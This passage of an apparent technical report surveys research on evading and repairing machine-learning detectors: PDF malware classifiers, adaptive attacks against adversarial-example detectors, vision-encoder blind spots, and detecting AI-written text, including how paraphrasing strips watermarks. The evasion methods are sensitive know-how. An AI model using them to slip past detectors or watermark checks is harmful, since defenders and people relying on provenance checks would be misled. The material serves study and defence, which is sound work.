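Sandboxing takes far more computing power than reading a file. Xu and colleagues' desktop computer ran 16 virtual machines at once and tested about 1,000 PDFs an hour. At that rate, the mail gateway that handles about a million files a week would need six such computers running all the time, and Gmail, with 300 billion attachments a week, would need about 1.8 million. Modern machines would be faster, but a large provider would still have to choose which files to run.

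Running only the files that a static detector flags as suspicious or uncertain saves time, but malware that closely imitates benign files may get a confident benign score and never reach the sandbox. Running a random sample of the other files as well would catch some of this malware, but it would also mean running many harmless files.

Running files in a virtual machine also causes delay. Each PDF took about a minute, which may be acceptable for an email but is a long time for someone waiting to open a program. Labelling new training data takes even longer. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days to rescan files before labelling them benign, so that antivirus products had time to recognise new malware.

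Changing the features can also make old training data unusable. The old labels are still valid, but the defender needs the original files to compute the new features. EMBER2024, for example, provides feature vectors but not the files, which researchers have to download separately. For dynamic features, even the original file may not be enough, because the servers the malware contacted may have shut down. Chen and colleagues add that a completely new feature set usually requires training the model from scratch.

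Every new static feature also depends on code that reads files made by attackers, and mistakes in that code can create new blind spots. Mimicus, for example, failed to decode the alternative keyword notation. Such mistakes can also mislead the researchers who test a detector, as EvadeML's incorrect feature vectors show. Even routine maintenance carries some risk. EMBER2024 switched parsers because the old one had become difficult to install, and two parsers may give different values for the same file.

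### Ranking features by the attacker's cost

A defender who can't measure everything needs a way to choose. Summiting the Pyramid, a method from the research organisation MITRE, ranks signals by how difficult they are for an attacker to avoid. MITRE designed it for detection rules that analysts write by hand, but the reasoning also applies to features for a learned detector. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* lists five levels:

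| Level | What the signal depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings, or something outside the defender's boundary |
| 3 | A tool already on the target's system, or something inside the boundary |
| 4 | Some ways of carrying out the attack technique |
| 5 | The technique itself, however the attacker carries it out |

Suppose an attacker schedules a malicious program to run later on a Windows computer. One rule could look for commands that use the standard scheduling tool, schtasks.exe. Another could look for the event that Windows logs when someone creates a task. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that the first rule is easier to evade, because an attacker may schedule the program without using the command line.

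The ranking also depends on where the defender collects the signal, for example from an application or the kernel (the core of the operating system). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) version has a separate table for signals from network traffic.

On this scale, the number of fonts in a PDF is probably at level 1, since it has nothing to do with the exploit. The path /OpenAction/JS might be at level 4, because some malicious PDFs need it and others don't use JavaScript.

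According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables*, a rule that requires two signals together is only as robust as the weaker one, because an attacker needs to avoid only one of them. A learned detector can have the same weakness even if nobody wrote such a rule. For example, an attacker can evade the toy detector by adding fonts, without changing the script.

A signal that is hard to evade can still be useless if it is common in benign activity. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) therefore scores a signal's *robustness*, or how hard it is to evade, separately from its *precision*, or how well it distinguishes malicious from benign activity. For example, EvadeML couldn't evade conserved features in PDFs, but many benign files had them too.

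Feffer also evaluates a set of rules by counting how many of the known ways to carry out a technique it can detect. If the rules detect two of eight, the coverage is 2/8, even though a conventional chart might mark the whole technique as covered. For a learned detector, a similar count could show whether a new feature covers most forms of an attack or just the one that prompted the defender to add it.

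MITRE's new calculator computes these scores automatically from a rule's text, using standard values for each type of signal. This makes it practical to compare many rules, but the values are estimates of how hard evasion would be, and they may be wrong. SL2013's designers expected structural paths to be difficult to manipulate, but EvadeML needed about five minutes per file to evade the classifier.

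## Do features learned from raw data avoid the problem?

In most of the detectors described so far, people chose the features, such as keyword counts or structural paths. A neural network can learn its own features from the raw bytes of a file, the pixels of an image or the words of a message. Retraining such a network can change its features as well as its final rule, and so can remove a feature blind spot. Whether it does depends on which layers the defender retrains and on whether the raw data contain the information that the old features missed.

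### Whole networks and frozen encoders

Suppose a network reads an entire PDF, but its last hidden layer holds only two values, one that rises with the number of scripts and one with the number of fonts. Like the toy detector, the final layer can't tell a harmless script from a malicious one, even though their bytes differ. The defender can remove this learned blind spot by retraining the whole network on enough examples of both, so that the earlier layers learn to pass the difference on.

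Training a large *encoder*, the part of a network that turns an input into a vector of features, is expensive. Many developers therefore freeze the weights of an existing encoder and train only a small classifier on its output. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) trains a linear classifier on each of 24 frozen encoders, the largest with about 8 billion weights, to detect people who try to fool face recognition, for instance with a photograph or a mask. A frozen encoder is a fixed feature map, so the limits derived earlier for fixed features apply to it in full.

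A frozen encoder can also be fragile when no two inputs collide. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can move an input's feature vector any distance, but only along a few random directions. They prove that if a classifier must classify every input, this attacker has a significant chance of success against at least one class, however well the encoder separates the classes. A classifier that can abstain can do better. Theirs finds the nearest training example and abstains if it is too far away, which they prove works when the classes are far enough apart. A mail gateway could send the files it abstains on to a sandbox. Like the tight boundaries described earlier, abstaining wouldn't stop mimicry.

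Retraining cannot recover information that the detector never collected. If the network reads only the first megabyte of each file, code in the second megabyte cannot affect the verdict. If a PDF's script downloads the harmful program after someone opens the file, the program isn't in the PDF's bytes. In other cases, the file contains the information, but it is very hard to use. Aghakhani and colleagues built fully encrypted programs that contained their own keys, but a network would have to learn to decrypt the programs.

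### Networks that ignore differences in meaning

Retraining the whole network can produce better features, but the network may do well on the training data without them. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied networks that give the same representation to inputs that people would put in different classes. They call this *excessive invariance*. In this report's terms, it is a collision in learned features.

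Most networks discard information at many points, so it is hard to find out what information they don't use. Jacobsen and colleagues built one that discards nothing until the last step. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and running it backwards recovers the image. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and used only 1,000 of the numbers to determine the category. Then they combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

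The network's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of some standard networks of its time. A similar attack on ResNet-152, an ordinary network, caused the same kind of failure, but the outputs matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. It measures how well a network predicts the training labels, so once one cue is enough for that, learning a second does not improve the loss. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, placed so that its position revealed the digit. The networks made no errors in training. When the researchers left the pixel out of the test images, an ordinary network misclassified 73.8% of them and the reversible one 57.1%, although the digits were as legible as before. PDFRate's reliance on missing fonts was a similar mistake, and EvadeML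 exploited it.

The paper's remedy adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the digit from the numbers that the network ignores. Training adjusts the network to make this classifier fail, which pushes information about the digit into the numbers that the network uses. With the same reversible network, the error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where the background texture revealed the digit during training, it fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper's headline gains of 38 and 28 points are larger because they compare the new method with the ordinary network. Changing the loss can therefore repair part of a learned blind spot without new measurements, but these networks still misread at least a third of the digits.

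### When training for robustness makes a network too rigid

One way to try to get better features is adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its classification when an input changes slightly. The risk is that some slight changes should alter the classification. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between two errors. A network is too sensitive if its classification flips after a change that leaves the true class alone, and too invariant if it keeps the same classification after a change that alters the true class.

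The trade-off assumes that the distance used to define a slight change disagrees with the true classes, meaning that some input is closer to an input of a different class than to another of its own class. Distances between files easily meet this condition. Suppose changing five bytes of a web address turns a harmless script malicious, while adding a 1,000-byte comment leaves a script's class unchanged. A defender trains a network to keep the same classification under any change of up to k bytes. If k is less than 5, the training gives no protection against the comment. If k is 5 or more, a network that fully meets this goal must classify the harmless and malicious scripts the same way.

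The trade-off shows that this training goal can't produce good detection with the wrong distance. It doesn't rule out good detection altogether, because a rule that classified every file correctly would make neither error. But Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that agrees with the true classes is as hard as solving the classification problem.

The experiments used the MNIST digits. One of the networks was proven to classify at least 87% of the test set correctly when every pixel may change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that these changes never alter the true digit. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into another digit, and 40 people labelled altered and unaltered images. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits and on 63% of 100 digits altered by a program.

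Networks with stronger protection did worse. In another test, the program changed about 26 pixels per image, and the researchers kept the images that people now read as a different digit. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of these, while five defended networks agreed on 27% to 58%, though some of the five were designed for other kinds of change. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but the defended networks still did worse than the undefended one.

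A limit of 0.4 allows very large changes, and digits are a simple case. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image collection had networks with strong robustness of this kind. But even training against changes smaller than 0.1 made networks more rigid than undefended ones. The result applies to a network's final classifications and implies nothing about its inner layers. Earlier work that Tramèr and colleagues cite found collisions harder to produce near the output of adversarially trained networks, which agrees with what Bhagoji and colleagues found for frozen layers.

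### Images that CLIP encodes alike

Blind spots in a widely used encoder can affect many systems at once. OpenAI trained the image encoder CLIP to match pictures with their captions, and many early vision-language models (language models that also accept images) used it without changing its weights. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP encodes almost identically.

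The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encoded as nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. To find pairs that looked different, they kept only those with a similarity below 0.6 under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They selected 150 of these pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The errors occurred on images that nobody had altered to fool a model.

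People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair of questions only if it answered both correctly, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Of the late-2023 models tested, all except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. Models built on CLIP also tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP. Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 5 billion weights, did better on only two of the nine kinds.

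Adding DINOv2 as a second encoder raised LLaVA's score from 6.0% to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions. The score of its successor, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, still barely above guessing. The test favoured this remedy because the researchers had selected image pairs that DINOv2 encodes differently. The new features helped, but a language model also has to learn to use them.

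"Blind" turned out to be too strong a word. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with language models that used the same frozen CLIP encoder. On a version of the CLIP-blind test converted to matching images with captions, CLIP got 14% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36% and a model based on LLaMA-3 got 50%. The difference was much larger on a test that asks whether one object is to the left or right of another:

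| Model, all with the same frozen CLIP encoder | Left/right pairs correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by a cheaper method | 68.9% |
| The same, given only CLIP's summary vector | 8.7% |
| Guessing | 25% |

CLIP scores far below chance because it tends to choose the same caption for both images in a pair, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

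The encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and 576 vectors for small patches of it. CLIP compares only the summary vector with the caption, while LLaVA receives the patch vectors, which contain the positions of objects. A classifier fitted to the summary vector would therefore have something close to a feature blind spot, which a classifier fitted to the patch vectors from the same frozen encoder would avoid. Before replacing an encoder, a defender should check whether the system is discarding part of its output.

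Changing the encoder's weights can also help. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP to capture more visual detail and improved its average score on a test built from CLIP-blind pairs. But the results didn't improve when Li and colleagues let the weights of SigLIP, a similar encoder, change during fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5's data. Changing the weights can repair a blind spot only if the training rewards capturing the missing detail.

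### Where newer models lose the detail

Several studies from 2026 find that the vision encoder keeps the relevant detail but the language model fails to use it. The evidence usually comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to test what information they contain. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe could read the number of objects from the vision encoder and from the first 40 layers of the language model with about 99% accuracy, yet the model's answers were often wrong. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) finds the same pattern when an image contradicts what the language model would otherwise predict.

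*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested six models on 83 examples where altering the image hardly affected the answer. Probes on the models' encoders could tell altered images from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, which was 66 to 71 points higher than the rate at which the answers changed. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a useless probe would still score 50% if the test had equal numbers of altered and original images, and the researchers had picked examples where one of the models rarely changed its answer. A probe can also detect an alteration without finding the detail that the question asks about.

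Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that a model can reason about a visual detail through its name, but often ignores details that have no name or invents descriptions for them. Fine-tuning on the specific task helped, and the gains generalised. Similarly, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) finds that a model can fail to recognise a concept that both its encoder and its language model represent, if that concept was missing from the paired images and text used to join them. This failure is a gap in training, so fixing it requires more samples rather than a new encoder.

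Current models still make such mistakes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) changed classic optical illusions so that the correct answer changed too, and many models kept their old answer. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 235 questions that people find easy. On the questions that included an image, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 67% and GPT-5.5 about 59%, and no model exceeded 60% at counting objects in images. Students had submitted the questions because leading models failed them in October 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show considerable progress on these questions since then. The benchmark can't show whether the remaining errors begin in the encoder or later.

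### Detecting AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text can use every word and still fail if AI and human writing overlap. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* applies the ceiling on the ROC curve, given earlier, to this problem. As language models imitate people more closely, the total variation distance between the two kinds of text shrinks, which lowers the best performance any detector can reach. An evader can reduce the distance further by having a capable model rewrite the text.

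The theorem doesn't say how large the distance is. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* calls the pessimistic conclusion too conservative, because a detector may be able to pool many samples. In the earlier example, pooling 101 files raised the distance from 0.1 to about 0.69. The Bhattacharyya coefficient BC gives a general rule, because the total variation distance is always at least 1 − BC. For n independent samples from one source, the coefficients multiply, so

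TVₙ ≥ 1 − BCⁿ.

If the two distributions differ, BC is less than 1 and the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast. If 55% of AI-written sentences and 45% of human ones had the yes-or-no feature from that example, BC would be about 0.995, and 600 independent sentences would give a distance of at least 0.95.

The optimists have partly answered the earlier objection that sentences are often correlated. According to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, they also derived how many samples are needed when the samples depend on each other. But the samples must still come from one source, so pooling works better for checking an account that posts thousands of automated reviews than for checking one essay that a student and a model may each have partly written.

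Pooling can also make an unfair detector worse. If one student's own sentences have the suspicious feature 55% of the time, a detector that pools 600 of them will almost certainly accuse that student. More samples reduce random error, but they increase the effect of any systematic resemblance between a person's style and a model's.

Both sides of this dispute published their arguments in 2023. The mathematics still holds, but researchers have to estimate the distance again for each new model and kind of writing, and an estimate for older models is a poor guide to newer ones.

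A *watermark* increases the distance on purpose. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each word, and the model chooses words from the favoured half more often. As an invented example, suppose human text uses the favoured half 50% of the time and watermarked text 70%. Flagging every 200-word text with at least 117 favoured words would then catch nearly all the watermarked texts and wrongly flag about 1% of the human ones. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* acknowledges that its limit may not prevent detection in this case, because the distance can be large.

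Rewriting can remove the advantage. If a paraphrase reduces the favoured share to 53%, the same threshold catches only about 7% of the texts. According to the survey, once rewritten text is close to human text, a watermark detector must either miss much of it or flag more human writing.

A provider could also store everything its model writes and let a detector search it. A long human text is very unlikely to match a stored one word for word, so an exact match is strong evidence that the model wrote the text, even if its style is indistinguishable from a person's. To catch a paraphrase, the search has to accept looser matches, which raises the risk of false alarms. Stored outputs and watermarks are both new information that the provider supplies, so neither helps detect text from a model whose operator doesn't take part.

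## What happens when attackers adapt to the new detector?

After a defender deploys a repaired detector, attackers can study it and change their malware again. Old evasions are a poor test of the repair because attackers built them to get past a different detector. Catching them all only shows how the repaired detector would do against attackers who don't adapt. The defender also has to test it with an *adaptive attack*, a new attack designed against the repaired detector.

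PDFRate's designers expected attackers to give the most informative features random values typical of benign files, so they proposed adding some malware altered in this way to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, confirmed that this worked against the expected attack, but the retrained classifier's accuracy was below 10% against their own mimicry attack. Adding samples of the mimicry attack to the training data restored resistance to it. In these tests, retraining worked only against attacks represented in the training data. The designers had also tested their expected attack only by altering feature vectors. When Šrndić and Laskov tried it on real files, it had little effect, because changing one feature disturbed others.

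### How ten detectors failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a neural network. Seven papers had proposed these methods within about a year. Each method faced three attackers. The first doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything about both the classifier and the detector. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have the trained model, so builds a substitute from similar data.

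The first and easiest test used a strong existing attack that was not adapted to the detector. Six of the ten detection methods did much worse against it than their designers had believed. But one method, proposed independently by two groups, did well. It trains a network to recognise altered images. On handwritten digits, one group's version detected 98.5% of the altered images and the other's detected 98%.

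The adaptive attack has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. For a chosen wrong class t, it looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where the first term keeps the change small, ℓ falls as class t pulls ahead of the others, and c balances the two. To include the detector, Carlini and Wagner combined both networks into a single classifier with an extra class for "altered". If Z_j is the classifier's score for digit j and Z_D is the detector's score, the extra class gets the score

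(Z_D + 1) · max Z_j.

When Z_D is above 0, meaning the detector would flag the image, this score exceeds every digit's score (as long as the highest digit score is positive). When Z_D is below 0, a digit has the highest score. An attack that gives digit t the highest score therefore evades both networks.

This attack succeeded every time against both versions of the detector. The average change to an image, measured as a straight-line distance, was 2.05 without a detector and 2.26 and 2.31 with the two versions. A detector that had caught more than 98% of attacks forced an informed attacker to make changes only 10% to 13% larger. Of the ten methods, five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

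Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula for adding the detector to the attack often made the defence look much stronger than it was. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. They also reason that if an attacker with full knowledge fails, one with less knowledge must fail too. This is true of the best possible attacks, but a poorly designed attack with full knowledge can fail where a good attack with less knowledge succeeds.

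Image defences continued to fail in this way. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reports that a stronger attack broke feature squeezing, which reduces the detail in the input. In malware research, too, results depend on the strength of the attack. In the 2026 Android comparison by Herzog and colleagues, the neural network DeepDrebin usually withstood an attack that used only its scores, but never one with full knowledge.

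### Lasting and temporary gains

A repair can help because its signal is costly to fake, or because attackers don't yet know about it. An adaptive test separates the two gains. Fix the false positive rate, and let D_old be the old detector's detection rate against attacks designed for it, D_new the new detector's rate against attacks designed for it, and D_reuse the new detector's rate against the old attacks. Then

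D_reuse − D_old = (D_new − D_old) + (D_reuse − D_new).

The left side is the improvement we would measure by testing on old attacks. The first bracket is the gain that lasts, and the second is the gain that disappears once attackers adapt.

Suppose the old detector caught 10% of the attacks aimed at it, and the new one catches 90% of those same attacks but only 35% of the attacks aimed at the new detector. Detection appears to have improved by 80 percentage points, but the gain falls to 25 points once attackers adapt. It may be even smaller, because D_new (here 35%) depends on the best attack the testers could find, and real attackers may find a better one.

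Conserved features and monotone rules are meant to provide a lasting gain, though each works only against certain kinds of change. Checking for traces of a particular attack tool usually helps only temporarily. Šrndić and Laskov, for example, changed PDFRate's features by adding text in a part of the file that PDF readers skip. They acknowledge that a defender who knew about the trick could detect it trivially, but they believe an attacker could make the changes elsewhere in the file, with more effort and a higher risk of breaking the exploit. A check for the added text would therefore work well until attackers noticed it, and after that it would only make evasion harder.

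### How much attackers need to know

The value of secrecy depends on what the defender keeps secret. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the real PDFRate service, which had 1,000 decision trees and scored each uploaded PDF by the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". They started with 100 malicious files from the service's training data, 97 of which scored 100%. They could set 35 features to almost any value and increase another 33, together about a third of all the features. They used a separate analysis service to check that each altered file was still malicious.

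The first of two attacks, mimicry, copied feature values from 30 benign files in turn and submitted only the version that did best against a local classifier. The second trained a local support vector machine, then changed the malicious file step by step to lower that model's score while keeping the file close to known benign ones.

An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to 42% with mimicry and to about 34% with the step-by-step attack. Also knowing the type of classifier lowered the mimicry score to 37%, and knowing the training data lowered the step-by-step score to 29%. With all three kinds of knowledge, mimicry lowered the score to 28%. For the best attack at each level of knowledge, knowing the features alone lowered the score by about 66 points, and knowing the rest lowered it by only about 6 more.

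This is strong evidence that hiding the training data and the algorithm would have protected PDFRate very little. It doesn't show whether hiding the features would have helped, because every attacker in the study knew most of them. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for attacking without that knowledge and left the question for later work.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances (the training data) and leverage (the features an attacker can change). They limited one of these at a time in two experiments. In the first, an attacker altered handwritten digits to evade a neural network. In the second, an attacker poisoned Drebin, the Android malware detector, by planting harmless-looking apps in its training data so that it would later pass a particular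 malicious app. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the target.

| Limit on the attacker | Evading the digit classifier | Poisoning the malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| Knows about 60% of the features | 7% | 12% |
| Knows 32% (digits) or 20% (malware) of the features | 3% | 3% |
| Uses a different model or training method | 10% to 20% | 33% to 35% |
| Has only part of the training data | 18% | 27% |
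| Has partly or wholly different training data | 18% to 19% | 21% to 29% |
| Can change only about 40% of the features | 34% | 32% |

(The paper describes 32% and 62% as the shares of pixels it removed from the digits, but its crops would leave those shares, so the table treats them as what the attacker knew.)

Hiding features from attackers reduced their success the most in both experiments, and they often didn't realise they had failed. When they knew 60% of the malware features, their attacks appeared to work 77% of the time on their own copy of the detector. Suciu and colleagues conclude that feature secrecy is the most promising defence for a linear classifier, and note that security companies often rely on undisclosed features.

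The digit result probably exaggerates the effect. Attackers without the exact network succeeded at most 20% of the time, so much of the fall from 80% to 7% would have happened even if the attacker had known every pixel. The hidden pixels were also the outer frame of the image, which is almost always blank in this dataset. The malware experiment is more convincing, but it tested poisoning, and results may differ for evasion.

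The two studies seem to disagree about how much an attacker needs the exact training data. Without it, the attack on the digits lost most of its success, but the attack on PDFRate lost little. This is probably because the digit attack made small changes that just crossed the boundary of the attacker's own network, and the target's boundary lay somewhere else. The PDF attacks moved files far into the benign region, so the exact position of the boundary mattered less.

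Feature secrecy also depends on attackers being unable to test their files against the detector, and the attackers in Suciu and colleagues' experiments could not query the target. EvadeML needed only a detector's scores to evade it, without knowing any features. If a detector runs on customers' computers, an attacker can buy a copy and test as many files as they like. Šrndić and Laskov note that PDFRate's percentage score revealed more than a verdict alone would have. Returning only the verdict reveals less per query, but an attacker can make up for this with more queries.

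### Keeping some features in reserve

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic propose keeping half of the informative features out of the deployed model, whereas defenders usually include them all. They argue that if every feature affects the verdict, an attacker who tests enough files can learn to imitate benign files in all of them, leaving the defender no features for detecting the attack or retraining.

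Suppose benign files have the features (1,1) and malware has (0,0). If a detector checks both values, an attacker learns from its verdicts to change both. The altered malware then has the features (1,1) and can't be distinguished from benign files. A detector that checks only the first value passes both (1,0) and (1,1), so an attacker who tests it learns nothing about the second. If the attacker changes only the first value, the defender can still recognise the malware by the second.

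The procedure begins by ranking the features according to how well each one separates the training classes. The features then go alternately to two models, so that each gets a fair share of the good ones. One model is deployed and gives the verdicts. The other stays hidden and scores the same inputs, and the defender tracks how often the two disagree:

PD_t = λ PD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) d_t,

where d_t is 1 if they disagree on input t and 0 otherwise. With λ = 499/500, the average mostly reflects the last several hundred inputs. If it moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the defender labels 500 further inputs. If these confirm that accuracy has fallen, the defender retrains both models on them.

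After an attack, the defender can keep the old division of features or make a new one. Sethi and Kantardzic tried both on four data sets: artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. Each test was a stream of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker first mixed trial inputs with ordinary malicious ones, then began the main attack halfway through the stream. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream.

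| Data | No updates | Ordinary drift monitor | Reserved features, same division | Reserved features, new division | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Without updates, accuracy in the second half must have been around 50%, so nearly all the attacks got through. The ordinary drift monitor never raised an alarm because it counts inputs the classifier is uncertain about, and the attacker had discarded those. The reserved features revealed the attack in all four streams, and the defender had to label only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs.

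With a new division of features after the attack, accuracy was 1.2 to 2.7 points lower than with every input labelled. With the old division, it was 0.3 to 10.3 points lower. Holding features in reserve accounts for only part of these gaps, which also reflect the delay in noticing the attack and the small number of labels for retraining. The largest gap, on the artificial data, may have occurred because the attack had already copied benign values in the deployed features, which retraining on those same features couldn't fully undo.

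Malware is much rarer in practice than in these streams. Suppose, using invented figures, that all 1,000 malicious files at the mail gateway described earlier get past the deployed model, and that the hidden model would flag 800 of them along with 10,000 benign files. The disagreement rate would rise from about 1% to 1.08%, which is easy to miss. But an analyst who inspected 500 of the files on which the models disagreed would find about 37 malicious ones, far more than in a random sample. So the hidden model may be more useful for deciding which files to label than for raising an alarm.

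Keeping the model hidden reduces protection now, since the defender could have used it to block those 800 files, but it lets the defender recover faster later. Blocking the files would reveal the model, because attackers would see their files rejected and start testing which changes help.

The method works best against attackers who learn by testing one change after another. An attacker who copies all of a benign file's features also copies the reserved ones, without needing to know that they matter. The mimicry attack on PDFRate copied as many benign features as it could, and EvadeML inserted entire pages from benign documents. Features that tend to change together cause a similar problem, because an attack that changes the deployed ones also changes the reserved ones. The reserved features should therefore be hard to change as well as informative.

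Making a new division after each attack also reveals features that used to be hidden. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could collect this information over several rounds. They knew of no documented case, but they advise keeping the old division as long as its accuracy is acceptable.

### Randomised and rotating detectors

A defender can also make the verdict partly random, for example by picking one of several models for each file or adding noise to the score. An attacker who changes a file and sees it pass then can't tell whether the change helped or the file passed by chance. According to the 2019 review of image defences, Carlini and Wagner concluded from their tests that randomness can increase the amount of change an attack needs.

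The difficulty is that attackers can repeat their queries. If a detector flags a file with probability p, an attacker who submits it n times can estimate p from the share of flags, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the detector flags one version of a file 50% of the time and another 40% of the time. With one query each, the attacker can hardly tell which is better. With 200 queries each, the difference is about twice its standard error, so the attacker will usually choose correctly. Randomness makes this step take hundreds of times more queries, which is an obstacle if the defender limits queries or watches for repeated ones. An attacker with a copy of the detector may need only a few extra minutes of computing.

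The defender could make the random choice depend on the file's contents, so that the same file always gets the same verdict. The attacker can then submit many slightly different versions of the file and average their verdicts instead. Neither design helps with a feature blind spot, because the limits for colliding files hold even when verdicts are random.

Attackers who send malware in bulk don't need a version that reliably evades detection. If a randomized detector flags each copy with an independent probability of 80%, the chance that at least one of ten copies gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A deterministic detector that flagged the file would stop all ten.

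A rotating detector changes on a schedule, such as by using a different model or set of features each week. This helps if attackers need longer than a week to learn the current detector, and if files that evade one detector don't evade the next. The second condition can easily fail. In the PDF experiments by Xu and colleagues, files made to evade SL2013 usually evaded PDFRate too, although the reverse was rare. An attacker facing a weekly rotation between these two detectors could have targeted SL2013 and got most files past both. Rotation would mainly have hindered attackers who targeted PDFRate.

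### Repeated attacks and delayed labels

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) treats the contest between attackers and detectors as continuing after deployment, whereas the usual approach is to train a model once and test it once. Baqazi's lecture slides on the paper define adversarial drift as changes that attackers design to evade a classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. Sethi and Kantardzic take from the same paper the idea of *data nullification*, a feature blind spot that develops over time as attackers imitate benign files so well that retraining on the existing features no longer works.

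In each round, attackers find an evasion, and the defender has to notice it, label samples, repair the detector and deploy it. Then the attackers start again. Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments assume that labels are available as soon as the defender asks for them, but in practice they can take weeks. EMBER2024's labels, for example, involved a 30-day wait. Repairs may also get slower each round. Retraining may take a day while the attacks still exploit gaps in the training data, but if attackers respond by making their malware look more like benign files to the detector, the defender eventually needs new features.

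The longer a repair lasts, the larger the share of time the detector works. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair takes the defender ten days, that attacks succeed during that time, and that attackers start work on a new evasion as soon as the repair is in place. If they need N days, the detector works for N days out of every N + 10. If the defender must first wait 30 days for labels, it works for N days out of every N + 40.

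| Time attackers need to evade the repair | Share of time protected, labels at once | Share of time protected, 30-day wait | Defender's work per protected day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9% | 2% | 10 days |
| 10 days | 50% | 20% | 1 day |
| 90 days | 90% | 69% | 0.1 days |

If a day of the defender's work costs $1,000 and a day of protection prevents $2,000 of damage, a repair that takes ten days of work costs $10,000 and has to last five days to pay for itself. The defender loses $8,000 on a repair that attackers overcome in a day, while a repair that lasts 90 days prevents $180,000 of damage.

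Faster repair helps most when attackers adapt quickly. If attackers need one day to adapt and labels arrive immediately, cutting the repair time from ten days to two raises the protected share from 9% to 33%. If they need 90 days, the same cut raises it only from 90% to 98%.

The calculation assumes that all attackers adapt at the same speed. If most of them keep using old tools for months, a repair that one skilled group evades in a day can still be worth ten days of work. But if that group sells its method, its single day of work defeats the repair for everyone. Counting days of work also leaves out the attacker's other losses. Wagner and Soto's disguised attack did not give the attacker the command line that the original would have provided, and a repair that forces this kind of loss can be worthwhile even if attackers get around it quickly.
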